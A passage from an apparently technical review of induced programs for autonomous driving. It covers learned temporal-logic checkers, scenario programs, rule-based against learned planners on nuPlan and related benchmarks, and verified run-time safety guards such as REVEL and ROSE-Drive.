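With only a few labels, many queries usually still fit. Users find it hard to search a video for more examples but easy to label a clip they are shown, so Quivr shows them the clip that divides the remaining queries most evenly. If 10 of 20 queries match a clip, either label eliminates 10 queries, but if 19 match, the more likely label eliminates only one.

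The driving tests used video from traffic cameras in Tokyo and Warsaw. Each task started with 2 positive and 10 negative clips, and Quivr then obtained 25 more labels. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine precision (the share of the query's matches that are correct) with recall (the share of the true cases that the query finds).

| Pattern | First 12 labels | 25 more, chosen by Quivr | 25 more, chosen at random |
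|---|---|---|---|
| Car turns from one lane into another (4 tasks) | 0.07 to 0.37 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.09 to 1.00 |
| Car accelerates for a while in its lane (2 tasks) | 0.67, 0.92 | 0.96, 0.99 | 0.88, 0.92 |
| Car is faster than one in the next lane (2 tasks) | 0.11, 0.16 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.21, 0.29 |
| Two cars stay close in parallel lanes | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Car turns into a lane where another is driving | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

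Quivr ended above 0.9 on eight of the ten tasks, and choosing the clips well made a large difference for most pairs of cars. Two neural networks given 25 extra labels scored 0.37 or less on every task except one turn, where one of them scored 0.86 and Quivr scored 0.80.

The last row is worrying because a turn into an occupied lane is the pattern a safety engineer would most want to find. The search allowed only three predicates and the correct query has four, but that was also true of the three tasks higher in the table that reached 1.00. Quivr's choice of clips seems able to sometimes lead the search towards the wrong queries.

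The labels came from queries that Mell and colleagues wrote by hand, so the scores measure how well Quivr recovers an existing definition from labels without mistakes. People who label overtakes as "too timid" will be less consistent than those queries.

### Learning temporal-logic formulas from drives

Other researchers learn temporal-logic formulas, the kind that engineers write to express traffic law. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network whose layers correspond to the parts of a formula. One layer compares positions with thresholds, the next applies "always" or "at some point" over a time interval, and the last two combine the results with "and" and "or". After training on labelled trajectories, the network can be read as a formula.

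Training needs a smooth version of the robustness score, but the usual smoothing can turn a true result into a false one. If a signal takes the values 1.1, 1, 0 and −1, "above 1 at some point" is true with a score of 0.1, but the usual smoothing gives about −0.2, and a negative score means false. Li and colleagues' version always keeps the correct sign.

They tested it on 2,000 simulated tracks for each of six behaviours, including stopping at a stop sign, switching lanes and overtaking. Across 30 classification tests, the highest and lowest misclassification rates were 10 percentage points apart, compared with 50 for a network with the usual smoothing.

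To separate overtaking from driving straight on, the network learned the formula "always x > −1.97". Lane 1 runs from −2 to 2, so the formula means that the car never leaves lane 1. It separates the two groups, but its opposite, "the car leaves lane 1 at some point", is a poor definition of overtaking because a recogniser based on it would report every lane change. Each simulated track also contains only one vehicle, so no car is being overtaken. Learning a proper definition would require data that includes other cars and negative examples that resemble overtaking, such as cars that change lanes and stay there.

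Real recordings often contain no examples of bad driving. In *FLoRA*, Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan (2025) learned rules from ordinary drives in nuPlan. A search rewarded only for approving good drives can settle on a rule that approves everything, such as "the car is comfortable or it is not". FLoRA counters this during training by gradually tightening the thresholds and favouring "and" over "or". In a test on car-following drives, switching off either measure made every learned rule trivial, while using both at suitable strengths produced no trivial rules.

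FLoRA learned 124 rules, which Xiong and colleagues used to choose among 15 candidate plans for a simulated car. The car scored 0.92 out of 1 for its driving with these rules, 0.90 with rules written by experts, and 0.79 with a neural scorer. People had designed all 83 predicates, so the search found only their thresholds and the connections between them.

Learned formulas can also describe what other drivers are likely to do. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas for different types of manoeuvre to predict where vehicles will go. It finds that the formulas improve predictions if the system can reliably estimate which conditions will hold.

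### Programs that generate and recognise scenarios

Companies commonly write simulated test scenarios in special-purpose languages, according to *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026). Hollander expected induced programs to serve as both checkers and test generators. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) showed how a scenario program can serve similar purposes.

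Kim and colleagues' programs are in Scenic, a language for describing traffic scenes with random elements. In one example, a car follows its lane until it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car, then changes lanes. The distance is a random number between 1 and 15 metres. To generate a test, a simulator picks a distance and runs the scene. To search recordings, their algorithm checks whether the program could have produced the recorded behaviour. A lane change 10 metres from the stationary car matches, because the random distance could have been 12, but one at 20 metres does not, because the distance is never more than 15.

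This helps engineers check a failure they found in simulation. They can search for real recordings of the same scenario and test whether the system fails on those too. If nothing matches, the scenario is probably missing from the dataset. Kim and colleagues report that their algorithm was more accurate than commercial vision-language models and orders of magnitude faster. But it searches the video's labels, so it will miss a scenario if the labels are wrong. Somebody also still has to supply the program.

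A language model can write a test scenario from a crash report. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a system that uses GPT-4o mini to turn a report's text and diagram into a program in an extended form of Scenic. An earlier system, ScenicNL, worked from police reports and used compiler errors to correct its code. A compiler can find invalid code, but it cannot detect that the program has put a car in the wrong lane. A report also describes a single crash, so it gives little guidance on how much speeds and distances should vary in the tests.

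A correct scenario can still fail to produce the interaction it was written to test. For example, if a test is meant to make a car turn left across oncoming traffic but the car approaches more slowly than expected, the oncoming vehicle may already have passed. A checker would then report a safe turn even though the car had nothing to avoid. In *Scenario Orchestration for Closed-loop Policy Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Rong, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether the intended interaction occurred before they judge how the car responded. In their tests, a fixed script produced the interaction in an average of 10 out of 18 attempts, while a controller that retimed and rerouted the other vehicles during the drive produced it in all 18.

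### Why judging is easier than driving

A policy has to choose an action within a fraction of a second in every situation it meets, whereas a recogniser for overtakes only has to identify overtakes and can take an hour without endangering anyone. In the driving tasks, Quivr's searches took between 23 seconds and about four and a half minutes on a graphics processor, including the searches after each new label.

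A program that runs after the drive can also use information that the driver did not have. FLoRA's rules require the other cars' positions over the next four seconds. A recording contains these positions, but a car on the road would have to predict them.

Mistakes in a recogniser are also easier to correct than mistakes in a policy. If an engineer sees that a recogniser reports every lane change as an overtake, they can add the condition that the car must pass another vehicle, then rerun the program on the same recordings. A policy's mistake changes what happens next, so the engineer needs a new drive to test the correction.

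### Never or not yet

Learning a checker is harder than learning a policy in one important respect. Hollander warned that program induction may be unable to distinguish "X should never happen" from "X has very, very low probability". A policy can often work without this distinction because it mostly meets common situations. Testers need it because they deliberately make rare events common to find serious bugs, many of which appear only after several such events in a row.

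Suppose 1,000 recordings of a roundabout contain no sirens. At the usual 95% confidence level, sirens could still occur in up to 3 of every 1,000 drives, or 300 a day for a fleet that makes 100,000 such drives daily. When the circle is empty, a checker based on M1 would report an error if a car correctly waits for the police, and would pass a car that drives on in front of them.

Xiong and colleagues saw a similar effect in FLoRA. One learned rule allowed a plan to exceed the speed limit only if the car was overtaking. In types of driving where overtaking was rare, the rule sometimes lost this exception and became a plain speed limit. More data could restore the exception, but would not show whether speeding to overtake is legal, and in many places it isn't.

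*How To Not Drive* (2021) extracts more information from missing behaviour by assuming that the driver's goals are known. It looks for actions that would serve those goals but that expert drivers never take. If crossing a solid line would save time at every junction and no expert does it, there is probably a rule against it. An action's absence is very weak evidence of a rule if nobody would gain from taking it.

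Researchers can also generate bad examples. *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior* (2019) did this by producing drives that break formulas about human driving. Many of these drives may have been so unlike real ones that a classifier could reject them and still accept clearly non-human behaviour. Neither method can determine what is forbidden, so an engineer has to decide that from the law or physics.

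A checker that learns from the same recordings as the driving program may share its blind spots. Like EvoPlan's formula, it can accept a bad habit that most of the recorded drivers have. The checker and the driving program may also use the same detector. If that detector misses motorcycles at night, both programs will treat an occupied lane as empty, and the checker will approve a lane change that causes a crash. It would help to give the checker separate recordings, better sensors and rules taken from the law.

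### Checking the checker

The obvious way to validate a learned checker is to compare it with people's judgements on drives it did not learn from, preferably on different roads. Quivr's evaluation used later footage from the same cameras, which is a weaker test. Some studies skip this comparison. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) uses logical formulas to sort simulated drives into classes and find missing classes. It evaluates whether the formulas can express the relevant properties, whether the sorting is fast enough and whether the results are useful, but not how often it misclassifies drives.

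People's labels can be wrong too. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) describes a way to tolerate some mislabelled examples by treating the search as an optimisation problem. Engineers should still look at the examples that the learned formula contradicts, since each may be a labelling mistake or an exception like the siren. Hollander also suggests feeding in more and different examples to see whether the program still works.

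Accuracy is hard to measure when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 clips contain a real violation, and an engineer needs two minutes to review each clip that a checker reports.

| | Sensitive checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 95 | 80 |
| Violations missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Review time | 36 hours | 6 hours |
| F1 score | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The strict checker has a much better F1 score but misses four times as many violations. For a safety test, finding 15 more dangerous drives may justify 30 extra hours of work. For a manufacturer with a thousand times as many clips, the same choice would take about 30,000 extra hours, which is impractical. Engineers who see ten false alarms for every real one may also stop looking carefully.

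Missed violations are also much harder to notice than false alarms. The sensitive checker misses 5 violations among the nearly 99,000 clips it does not report. If engineers reviewed 1,000 of those clips at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the 5. A better test is to plant known violations, for example by altering recorded drives, and count how many the checker finds. This only measures how well the checker finds the kinds of violation that somebody thought to plant.

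False alarms are a bigger problem if the program runs in a moving car. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) notes that developers often prioritise recall over precision for safety. In its example of a car approaching a crossing, this choice makes the car more likely to stop when there is no pedestrian.

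## Why whole driving policies are hard to induce

Unlike a checker, a program that does all the driving must output an action for every scene the car can meet. Some of the difficulty of inducing such a program comes from the search, and a better search would remove it. The rest would remain even if the search always found the best program the policy language can express.

### Perception error and the guarantee

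Almost all the induced driving policies described so far read a symbolic state from a simulator or dataset. A proof about such a program does not by itself cover errors in a real car's perception system.

A proof can allow for small errors if their size can be bounded. The braking rule that meets the RSS requirement brakes below 56.5 metres when both cars travel at 20 m/s. Suppose the measured speed can be up to 1 m/s too low and the measured gap up to 5% too large. The cars may then be travelling at 21 m/s, where the safe distance is 60.6 metres, and a true gap of 60.6 metres may be measured as 63.6 metres. A rule that brakes below a measured 63.6 metres therefore still meets the requirement at this speed, but it no longer agrees with the driver in the original record, who kept going at 60 metres. With these perception errors, no threshold satisfies both the requirement and the record.

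If the perception system fails to detect the car ahead, no margin helps, because the program has no gap to compare with its threshold. An engineer can at best estimate how often this happens, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

Induction would avoid the problem if it could also write the perception system as readable rules. In his 2017 Foretellix post, Hollander found this hard to imagine for sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one description of the scene. Machine-vision researchers had tried for years to perfect such rules before turning to neural networks. People who knew the field told him that induction might eventually succeed. The practical alternative is to use a neural network for perception and give its output to the induced program.

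Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, tested how well explicit planners perform in this arrangement by keeping the perception part of the end-to-end model UniAD and replacing its learned planner with sixteen hand-written textbook planners. These received the network's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, including any errors. The main test, HUGSIM, renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives, inserts other cars and scores each drive from 0 to 100.

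Nine of the sixteen planners scored higher than UniAD's learned planner, and the best raised the average score from 32.0 to 41.8. In 31 of the 182 runs where UniAD's planner hit a car, the best textbook planner completed the route. Both planners used the same perception network, so perception alone cannot explain those 31 crashes. An explicit planner can therefore compete with a neural one on imperfect perception. However, 41.8 is still a poor score, and the experiment gives no guarantee about what the car does when a detection is wrong.

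### Programs written in the wrong terms

If the policy language lacks the right primitive, a search may still find a plausible program made from the wrong ones. Suppose drivers slow down near a school because of children on the pavement, but the language has primitives only for the time of day and the number of parked cars, not for pedestrians. Induction might return "slow down between 8 and 9 if cars are parked on both sides", which could match every recording from term time without describing why the drivers slowed down.

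Hollander compares the problem to a system that explains the decisions of a neural network that identifies birds. The explanations are in fairly good English, but they depend entirely on a vocabulary that people chose and may have nothing to do with how the network reached its answer. He hopes such cases will be easy to spot in program induction. His test is to try the program on more, and different, examples. If it keeps working, he says, we may as well call it the right model.

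An engineer can run this test by checking the same program's output on new drives, or by repeating the whole search to see whether it returns the same program. Repeating the search has already been useful for car-following formulas. When Abassi and colleagues did this under different conditions, only the first term was stable, so an engineer should trust the second term less.

It is hard to choose examples that are different enough. A few August mornings, with the same parked cars but no children, would disprove the school rule, whereas another thousand term-time mornings would not. But to choose August, an engineer must already suspect that children matter. The test is therefore good at rejecting programs, but a program may pass only because the test didn't include an example that would expose its error.

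### 8.9 trillion structures

Adding primitives makes it less likely that the right one is missing, but it also makes the search harder. The driving program that Sun and colleagues learned from human demonstrations has 12 cells in a row, each with 12 possible operations. This gives 12^12, or about 8.9 trillion, structures before the search tunes any constants. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 280 years. A thirteenth operation would multiply the count by 2.6, and a thirteenth cell by 12. Many of the 8.9 trillion structures must behave identically, but even if only one in a million were distinct, nearly nine million would remain, and each would have to be tested by driving it in a simulator.

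Sun and colleagues avoid enumerating every structure by learning a probability for each operation in each cell, 144 numbers in all. Their search ran for 500 rounds, so if every round drew a new structure, it tried about one in 18 billion of the possibilities. Gradients make such a short search possible because each result adjusts many choices at once, but every operation then needs a usable derivative, and a much better program could still be among the untried ones. We can't tell from the finished program's collision rates whether the search missed a better program or the language doesn't contain one.

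A sketch removes most candidate programs before the search begins, and the TORCS search timed out without one. But the program it finds has to fit the sketch. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object that this greatly limits the possible programs and that somebody has to design new templates for each task.

Their own method searches a learned numerical representation of programs instead of using a template. They generated 50,000 random programs for Karel, the grid world with a simple robot, and used most of them to train a network that turns a program into a list of numbers and back. Programs that behave similarly get similar numbers. The search picks lists of numbers, decodes them into programs, runs the programs, and moves towards the lists whose programs performed best.

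This search fully solved a stair-climbing task and a maze. On a task where the robot must collect a marker from every cell, its programs scored 0.45, compared with 0.90 for a neural network. Trivedi and colleagues' handwritten solution to this task is longer and more complex than most of the random programs, so the search had to find a kind of program that its training had barely covered.

A language model has trained on far more code and can start from a reasonable draft, but its failures are less informative than those of an exhaustive search. When a search covers every program of a certain form and finds nothing, the engineer knows that no program of that form will work. In the repair of the braking rule, for example, no straight-line threshold could satisfy both the driver's record and the requirement, which justified moving to a longer template. If a language model fails after 2,000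 attempts, the engineer cannot tell whether the right program does not exist or the model did not write it.

### When a program stops being readable

Longer programs can cover more situations, but they can also be harder to read, and readability is one reason to use programs. Zeng and colleagues measured how ADRD's decision trees grew as traffic increased on a simulated four-lane motorway, with the language model instructed to drive aggressively.

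| Traffic density | Nodes | Branches | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 49 | 56 | 10 |
| 1.00 | 61 | 60 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 65 | 68 | 34 |

The last tree has only a third more nodes than the first but is more than three times as deep. If every test has two outcomes, a tree with 65 nodes contains 32 tests, so a depth of 34 suggests that the tests form an almost unbroken chain. A strict tree has one fewer branch than it has nodes, but the first and last trees have slightly more branches than that, so some of their paths probably rejoin. In code, this chain would be a long series of "else if" lines. Each line may be easy to read, but the last rule applies only when about 30 earlier conditions have failed, and a reader has to remember all of them to know when the rule applies.

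The table apparently describes one tree per density, so some of the jump may be chance, because a language model can write the same logic as a chain or as a more balanced tree. These densities are also low. Zeng and colleagues chose them so that the aggressive programs would stay largely collision-free. Their main driving tests used densities from 2.0 to 3.0, for which they report no node counts.

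Whether a program is too large to read depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader can find out why the car braked by following one path through the tree, which takes at most 34 steps here. Finding out whether the car could ever move into an occupied lane requires checking every path that ends in a lane change, which a solver can do easily even for much larger trees.

Zeng and colleagues describe their trees as easy for experts to read but did not test this on anyone. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts with a basic understanding of programming to improve Karel programs that did poorly on three tasks. Three edits raised the average reward by 97%, and five raised it by 125%. This is encouraging, because editing a program successfully is a harder test of readability than rating it as clear. But Trivedi and colleagues thank only three participants in their acknowledgements, and the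 programs were probably short, since no training program had more than 44 symbols.

Paleja and colleagues also used small trees in their study, which found that people checked decision trees for driving more quickly than neural networks. Neither result gives much reason to think that people could review a program long enough to handle city driving.

### How far a short set of rules can drive

Hand-written planners offer another way to judge what rules can do. If a person can write a compact program that drives well, a good enough search over the same language could in principle find it. The hand-written program's score is therefore a lower bound on the best score possible in that language.

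Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared hand-written and learned planners in nuPlan's simulator, on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The simplest hand-written one was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula from 2000:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²]

In this equation, v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* a safety margin. The constant a limits the acceleration, and δ determines how the acceleration falls as the car approaches its target speed. On an empty road, the last term is close to zero and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. When the gap shrinks to the safety margin, the last term equals 1 and the car can no longer accelerate.

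Dauner and colleagues built a planner called PDM-Closed around this formula. It works as follows.

1. It finds the centre line of the lanes along the route.
2. It assumes that all other road users will keep their current speed and direction.
3. It uses IDM to generate 15 plans, with five target speeds on each of three lines: the centre line and parallel lines one metre to either side.
4. It simulates each plan for four seconds, scores it for obeying traffic rules, making progress and comfort, and picks the best.
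5. If the best plan would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

The table shows scores out of 100. The other cars either replay their recorded paths or react to the car being tested by following the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The last column measures how closely a plan matches what the human driver did over the next eight seconds.

| Planner | Type | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | Match with human driver |
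|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 53 | 50 | 82 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 73 | 72 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 50 | 54 | 86 |
| IDM | Rules | 76 | 77 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 92 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Both | 93 | 92 | 84 |

IDM alone drove better than every learned planner, and PDM-Closed drove far better than they did. The planner that best matched the human driver was one of the worst at driving. Small errors in its plans accumulated until the car left the road. Comparing its plans with recorded drives cannot reveal this problem because the recorded car always stays on course.

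PDM-Hybrid uses a neural network to correct PDM-Closed's plan, but only beyond the first two seconds. The simulator's controller uses only those two seconds, so the two planners drive identically, and the network improves only how closely the plan matches the human driver's trajectory. When Dauner and colleagues let the network correct the whole plan, the score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 58. An early version of the hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the organisers' account of the challenge, describes the best closed-loop entry as mostly rule-based.

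Several features of the test favoured the rules. All the planners received the true positions of objects and a detailed map. PDM-Closed scores its plans with a function much like the benchmark's own. The reactive cars used IDM, which Dauner and colleagues admit makes them unrealistically passive. PDM-Closed cannot change lanes, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) says this tends to make it overly cautious.

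### Rare situations and more realistic traffic

Tests focused on unusual situations expose the missing lane changes. InterPlan adds obstacles, extra traffic and new destinations to nuPlan scenes, and PDM-Closed scores only 42 on it. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) extends PDM-Closed into a planner called RAD, which scores 72. RAD searches for a new path at every step instead of only at the start, considers neighbouring lanes and can relax some rules when the road is blocked. It also tries manoeuvres taken from clusters of recorded human drives, so it is not entirely hand-written. A learned planner from the same team, built on a small language model, scores 40.

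On another test, using scenes where PDM-Closed does badly, RAD scores 80.5 and PDM-Closed 75.2, while a replay of the human driver scores 86.0. RAD closes about half the gap between PDM-Closed and the human driver. Much of the apparent weakness of rules came from an action missing from the vocabulary.

Roadworks are harder, because following the centre line on a map is no longer a good rule when cones block the lane. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) turned dashcam videos of American roadworks into 2,201 test scenes. PDM-Closed scored 53.0, compared with 17.7 to 32.7 for three purely learned planners and 57.5 for a hybrid. But it left its permitted lanes in 27% of scenes. When any lane on the map was allowed, this fell to 9%.

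*Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports similar results for scenes where collisions are likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, PDM-Hybrid scores 0.65, PDM-Closed 0.64 and Diffusion Planner 0.37. Diffusion Planner is a neural network that produces a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. It made more progress than the other two but was much less safe.

The ranking on hard scenes changes when the surrounding cars behave more like people. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM cars with cars controlled by a neural traffic model. On hard scenes, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7. It seems more likely that PDM-Closed had benefited from traffic that followed the same formula as its own plans than that Diffusion Planner suits the new traffic model, which is also a diffusion model. PlanTF,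 a learned planner of a different kind, also rose by 13 points, and a replay of the human driver's path rose by 17. On ordinary scenes, PDM-Closed kept a small lead over Diffusion Planner, 90.6 to 88.5.

On nuPlan's ordinary scenes with IDM traffic, the best learned planners have caught up. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 93.8 for GIGAFLOW, which trained entirely in simulation against copies of itself, without nuPlan's recordings. The paper's own hybrid, which chooses between the plans of PDM-Closed and a partly learned planner, scores 94.2. Each row of the next table comes from a single study.

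| Test | Best rule-based planner | Best purely learned planner | Best hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes, IDM traffic | 92.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| InterPlan | 72 | 40 | 74 |
| Roadworks, replayed traffic | 53.0 | 32.7 | 57.5 |
| Hard scenes, neural traffic | 67.3 | 75.7 | 67.4 |

Comparing scores between studies is risky. Diffusion Planner scores 24.7 on InterPlan according to Le Large and colleagues but 52.9 in *GRID-Planner* (2026), so the two must have used different settings. *GRID-Planner* reports 57.3 for its own learned planner, but it is unclear whether this planner would beat RAD under the same conditions. RAD is also missing from the test with neural traffic, so these results don't show whether a rule-based planner that changes lanes would have kept its lead there.

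### Limits that remain with a perfect search

A better search could find many of RAD's improvements without a person. Lane changes and replanning are easy to express in code, so a search with the right primitives and enough time could find them. A better search could also fix badly chosen constants. For example, one of Look's methods for choosing the car's speed did poorly in HUGSIM because, with its tuned settings, it barely accelerated from the start.

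Missing information also makes whole driving policies hard to induce. Le Large and colleagues examined the 16 collisions in 1,118 scenes that their hybrid caused according to the benchmark. Twelve came from flaws in the benchmark. They traced the other four to noise in the recorded positions and to the assumption that other road users keep their speed and direction. Even a perfect search over programs that use this simple forecast could probably avoid such collisions only by finding a program that drives more cautiously everywhere. A neural forecast might be more accurate, but a safety proof would then need to allow for the network's mistakes as well as for what other drivers might do.

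Some situations are hard for every kind of planner. When cars in HUGSIM deliberately steered at the test car, Look's best textbook planner did no better than UniAD's learned one. Most of HUGSIM's hardest scenes are of this kind, and no planner that Look lists scores above 14.1 out of 100 on them. The textbook planner's low scores there are therefore weak evidence against programs in particular.

Ghosh and colleagues, who developed RAD, expect rules to fail in situations that depend on social norms or on drivers negotiating who goes first. This is plausible, since it is hard to name the quantities such a rule would use. But their results provide little support for it. Adding the language-model planner to RAD raised the InterPlan score only from 72 to 74, though InterPlan may contain few such situations.

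A perfect search can still leave out rules for rare events, and can be more likely to do so than a poor one. Suppose the recordings contain one police siren, and the search minimises total error plus complexity, as the π-machine does. An exception for sirens might add one level of depth and one constant, raising the complexity term by 15 points. If handling the siren correctly reduces the error by only 10 points, the best-scoring program omits the exception. A perfect search will always return that program, but a poor search might keep the exception by luck.

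With two sirens in the recordings, the exception would save 20 points, enough to justify including it. Engineers can also give rare events more weight or add exceptions by hand, but only for events someone has thought of.

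## Running programs beside a neural driving model

Engineers who doubt that either rules or a neural network can drive alone can combine the two. The nuPlan hybrids either had a network correct a rule-based plan or chose between two finished plans. Most newer systems keep an end-to-end driving model unchanged and add programs around it. How useful a proof about such a program is depends on what the program controls.

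### What the program controls

The program can choose the manoeuvre and leave the network to plan the path. If a lorry blocks the lane, for example, the program chooses whether to wait or pass on the left. A solver might prove that the program never chooses to pass while the symbolic state lists a vehicle in the left lane. But this proof covers only the program's choice. The network could still swing out too early or cut back in too soon, so the proof doesn't rule out collisions unless something else checks the path.

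Alternatively, the program can take over one channel, usually speed, while the network steers. Because the program's output goes to the pedals, a solver could show that the program never commands a speed above the limit, however badly the network steers. But collisions depend on both speed and steering. A speed program might keep the car 56.5 metres behind the one ahead, and the network could then steer into the next lane, where another car is 10 metres away.

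A more useful property for a speed program is that the car can always stop within the clear part of whatever path the network proposes. This covers both good and bad paths, provided the car follows them. It can fail if the network suddenly switches to a path with less clear road, because the car may already be going too fast to stop within it.

A safety filter checks each finished command and replaces any that breaks a condition. A proof about the filter can cover the whole vehicle, because no command reaches the brakes or the steering without passing through it. However, the filter has to act while a safe alternative still exists. If it waits until the next command would cause a crash, every alternative may cause one too.

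### Switching to a verified fallback

Run-time assurance checks whether a fallback would still work after the proposed action. An unproved controller drives most of the time. The fallback, a program with a safety proof, takes over whenever the next action would take the vehicle outside the region the proof covers.

The earlier proof about a car approaching a stationary queue shows how the filter works. Braking at 4 m/s² avoids a collision as long as v² ≤ 8g, where v is the speed and g the gap. Suppose the car is travelling at 18 m/s, 50 metres from the queue, and the filter checks one decision per second. The condition holds, since v² is 324 and 8g is 400. If the network proposes holding its speed, the gap will be 32 metres after one second, and 8g will have fallen to 256, which is less than 324. The filter therefore rejects the action and brakes at 4 m/s². If the network had proposed braking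 at 2 m/s², the car would be travelling at 16 m/s after one second, with a gap of 33 metres. The filter would allow this, because v² would be 256 and 8g would be 264.

More frequent checks make the filter less intrusive. With ten checks per second, the car could hold 18 m/s until the gap fell to about 40.5 metres.

Zhu and colleagues built a guard that works this way, with their synthesised program as the fallback. They ran each network 1,000 times, with 5,000 decisions per run.

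| Task | Runs that became unsafe without the guard | Times the guard intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Staying out of roadside canals | 61 | 236 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 |
| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 |

The guard prevented every unsafe run and rarely intervened. Even in the eight-car platoon, it overrode only about one decision in 4,600. It intervened more often there because the network tended to propose another unsafe action right after each correction and needed several corrections before it could drive safely again.

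The proof covers the whole vehicle only if the model it assumes is accurate. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2 m/s² instead of the assumed 4. The filter still lets the car approach the queue at 18 m/s until the gap is 40.5 metres. Braking from there, the car hits the queue at nearly 13 m/s (46 km/h), even though the filter has worked as proved.

### REVEL guards the network while it learns

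Zhu and colleagues added the guard after training their networks, so nothing prevented crashes during training. This is harmless in a simulator but not in a real car. REVEL, the system Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) present in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, has a guard from the start of training. It uses a worst-case model of the car to calculate every state that the network's action could lead to. If all of these states are inside the invariant of a verified program, REVEL uses the network's action, and otherwise it uses the program's action.

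A guard that never changed would limit what the network could learn, because the network could never leave the region that the first program's proof covers. REVEL therefore updates the program as well, in a loop with three steps:

1. It "lifts" the current program into a combined policy, with the program and its invariant guarding a network.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the network by gradient steps while the guard stays fixed.
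3. It "projects" the improved policy back into the policy language, by searching for a program that behaves similarly and has a safety proof. This program becomes the next guard.

PROPEL uses a similar loop to find better programs, but without the guard or the proof. REVEL verifies only programs, which avoids the impractical job of re-verifying a network after every update.

Suppose the first program for the queue example always brakes at 4 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s then needs 50 metres to stop, so with this program the network can't learn to brake any later. If the network learns to brake harder near that limit, the next program might brake at 6 m/s², which stops the car in 33.3 metres. The network can then explore the extra 16.7 metres safely, as long as the worst-case model allows for braking that hard.

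The driving benchmarks were adaptive cruise control, a racing task, and several versions of a task in which a car travels along a road. The policies took a few numbers as input, not camera images. Anderson and colleagues report that REVEL kept exploration safe in many cases where Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard method for learning under safety limits, did not. REVEL could also find better policies than earlier methods with verified exploration.

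People still had to write the worst-case models and the first program, and the guarantee covers only a bounded stretch of driving. Each new program also needs a new proof, which would take a lot of work for programs as large as the motorway planner that König and colleagues checked.

### ROSE-Drive's skills and contracts

*ROSE-Drive*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues, uses programs to guide a driving model's route, replace some of its outputs and filter its commands. The driving models' weights are frozen. A small vision-language model, which processes both images and text, analyses the scene every quarter of a second and proposes tasks, such as merging into traffic. Ordinary code matches each proposal to tracked objects and assigns it to a skill, a program for one kind of manoeuvre.

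There are four families of skills, for interacting with traffic, passing obstacles, obeying rules and guiding the route. Each skill has a contract that specifies

- when the skill applies,
- which of the three channels it needs (navigation, steering or speed),
- how it calculates its output,
- when its task is complete, and
- when the network is ready to take over again.

The traffic skill shows how the channels combine. It predicts where other vehicles will be over the next eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. It then searches for a series of accelerations along an available path, often the network's own. These accelerations must either get the car clear of the traffic or leave it room to stop first. In one merge, the network's steering was fine but the network commanded full braking, so the system kept the steering and used the skill's throttle.

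A task can also continue after the proposal that started it has ended. In one test, the vision-language model stopped proposing to pass an obstacle while the car was still 2.63 metres to the side of its lane. The skill continued until the car was back in its lane.

Before the traffic skill returns control to the network, it uses the RSS formula to check the gaps in front and behind. The check assumes a response time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 6 m/s² for the front one. When both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the required gap is 35.2 metres. The network then drives for a trial period of up to two seconds, during which the skill can take over again. A filter checks every combined command and can brake or limit the speed.

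These contracts are conditions that the software tests while driving. Huang and colleagues report simulation scores, but nobody has proved that a skill meets its contract or that skills that meet their contracts are safe when used together.

### Revising the skills from driving records

Coding agents that use Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 revise the skills between versions. They read records of what the system observed, which commands it applied and how the car moved. They find the requirement the car failed to meet, change the code and test it.

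A pedestrian near the exit of a turn can be in the car's path without being in front of it, because the car has not finished turning. One revision makes the code look for conflicts along the intended path. Another revision applies when a vehicle partly blocks the lane just before a junction. The skill for crossing the junction could reserve channels that the skill for passing the vehicle needed first. The new code delays the crossing task if there is room to finish passing before the junction.

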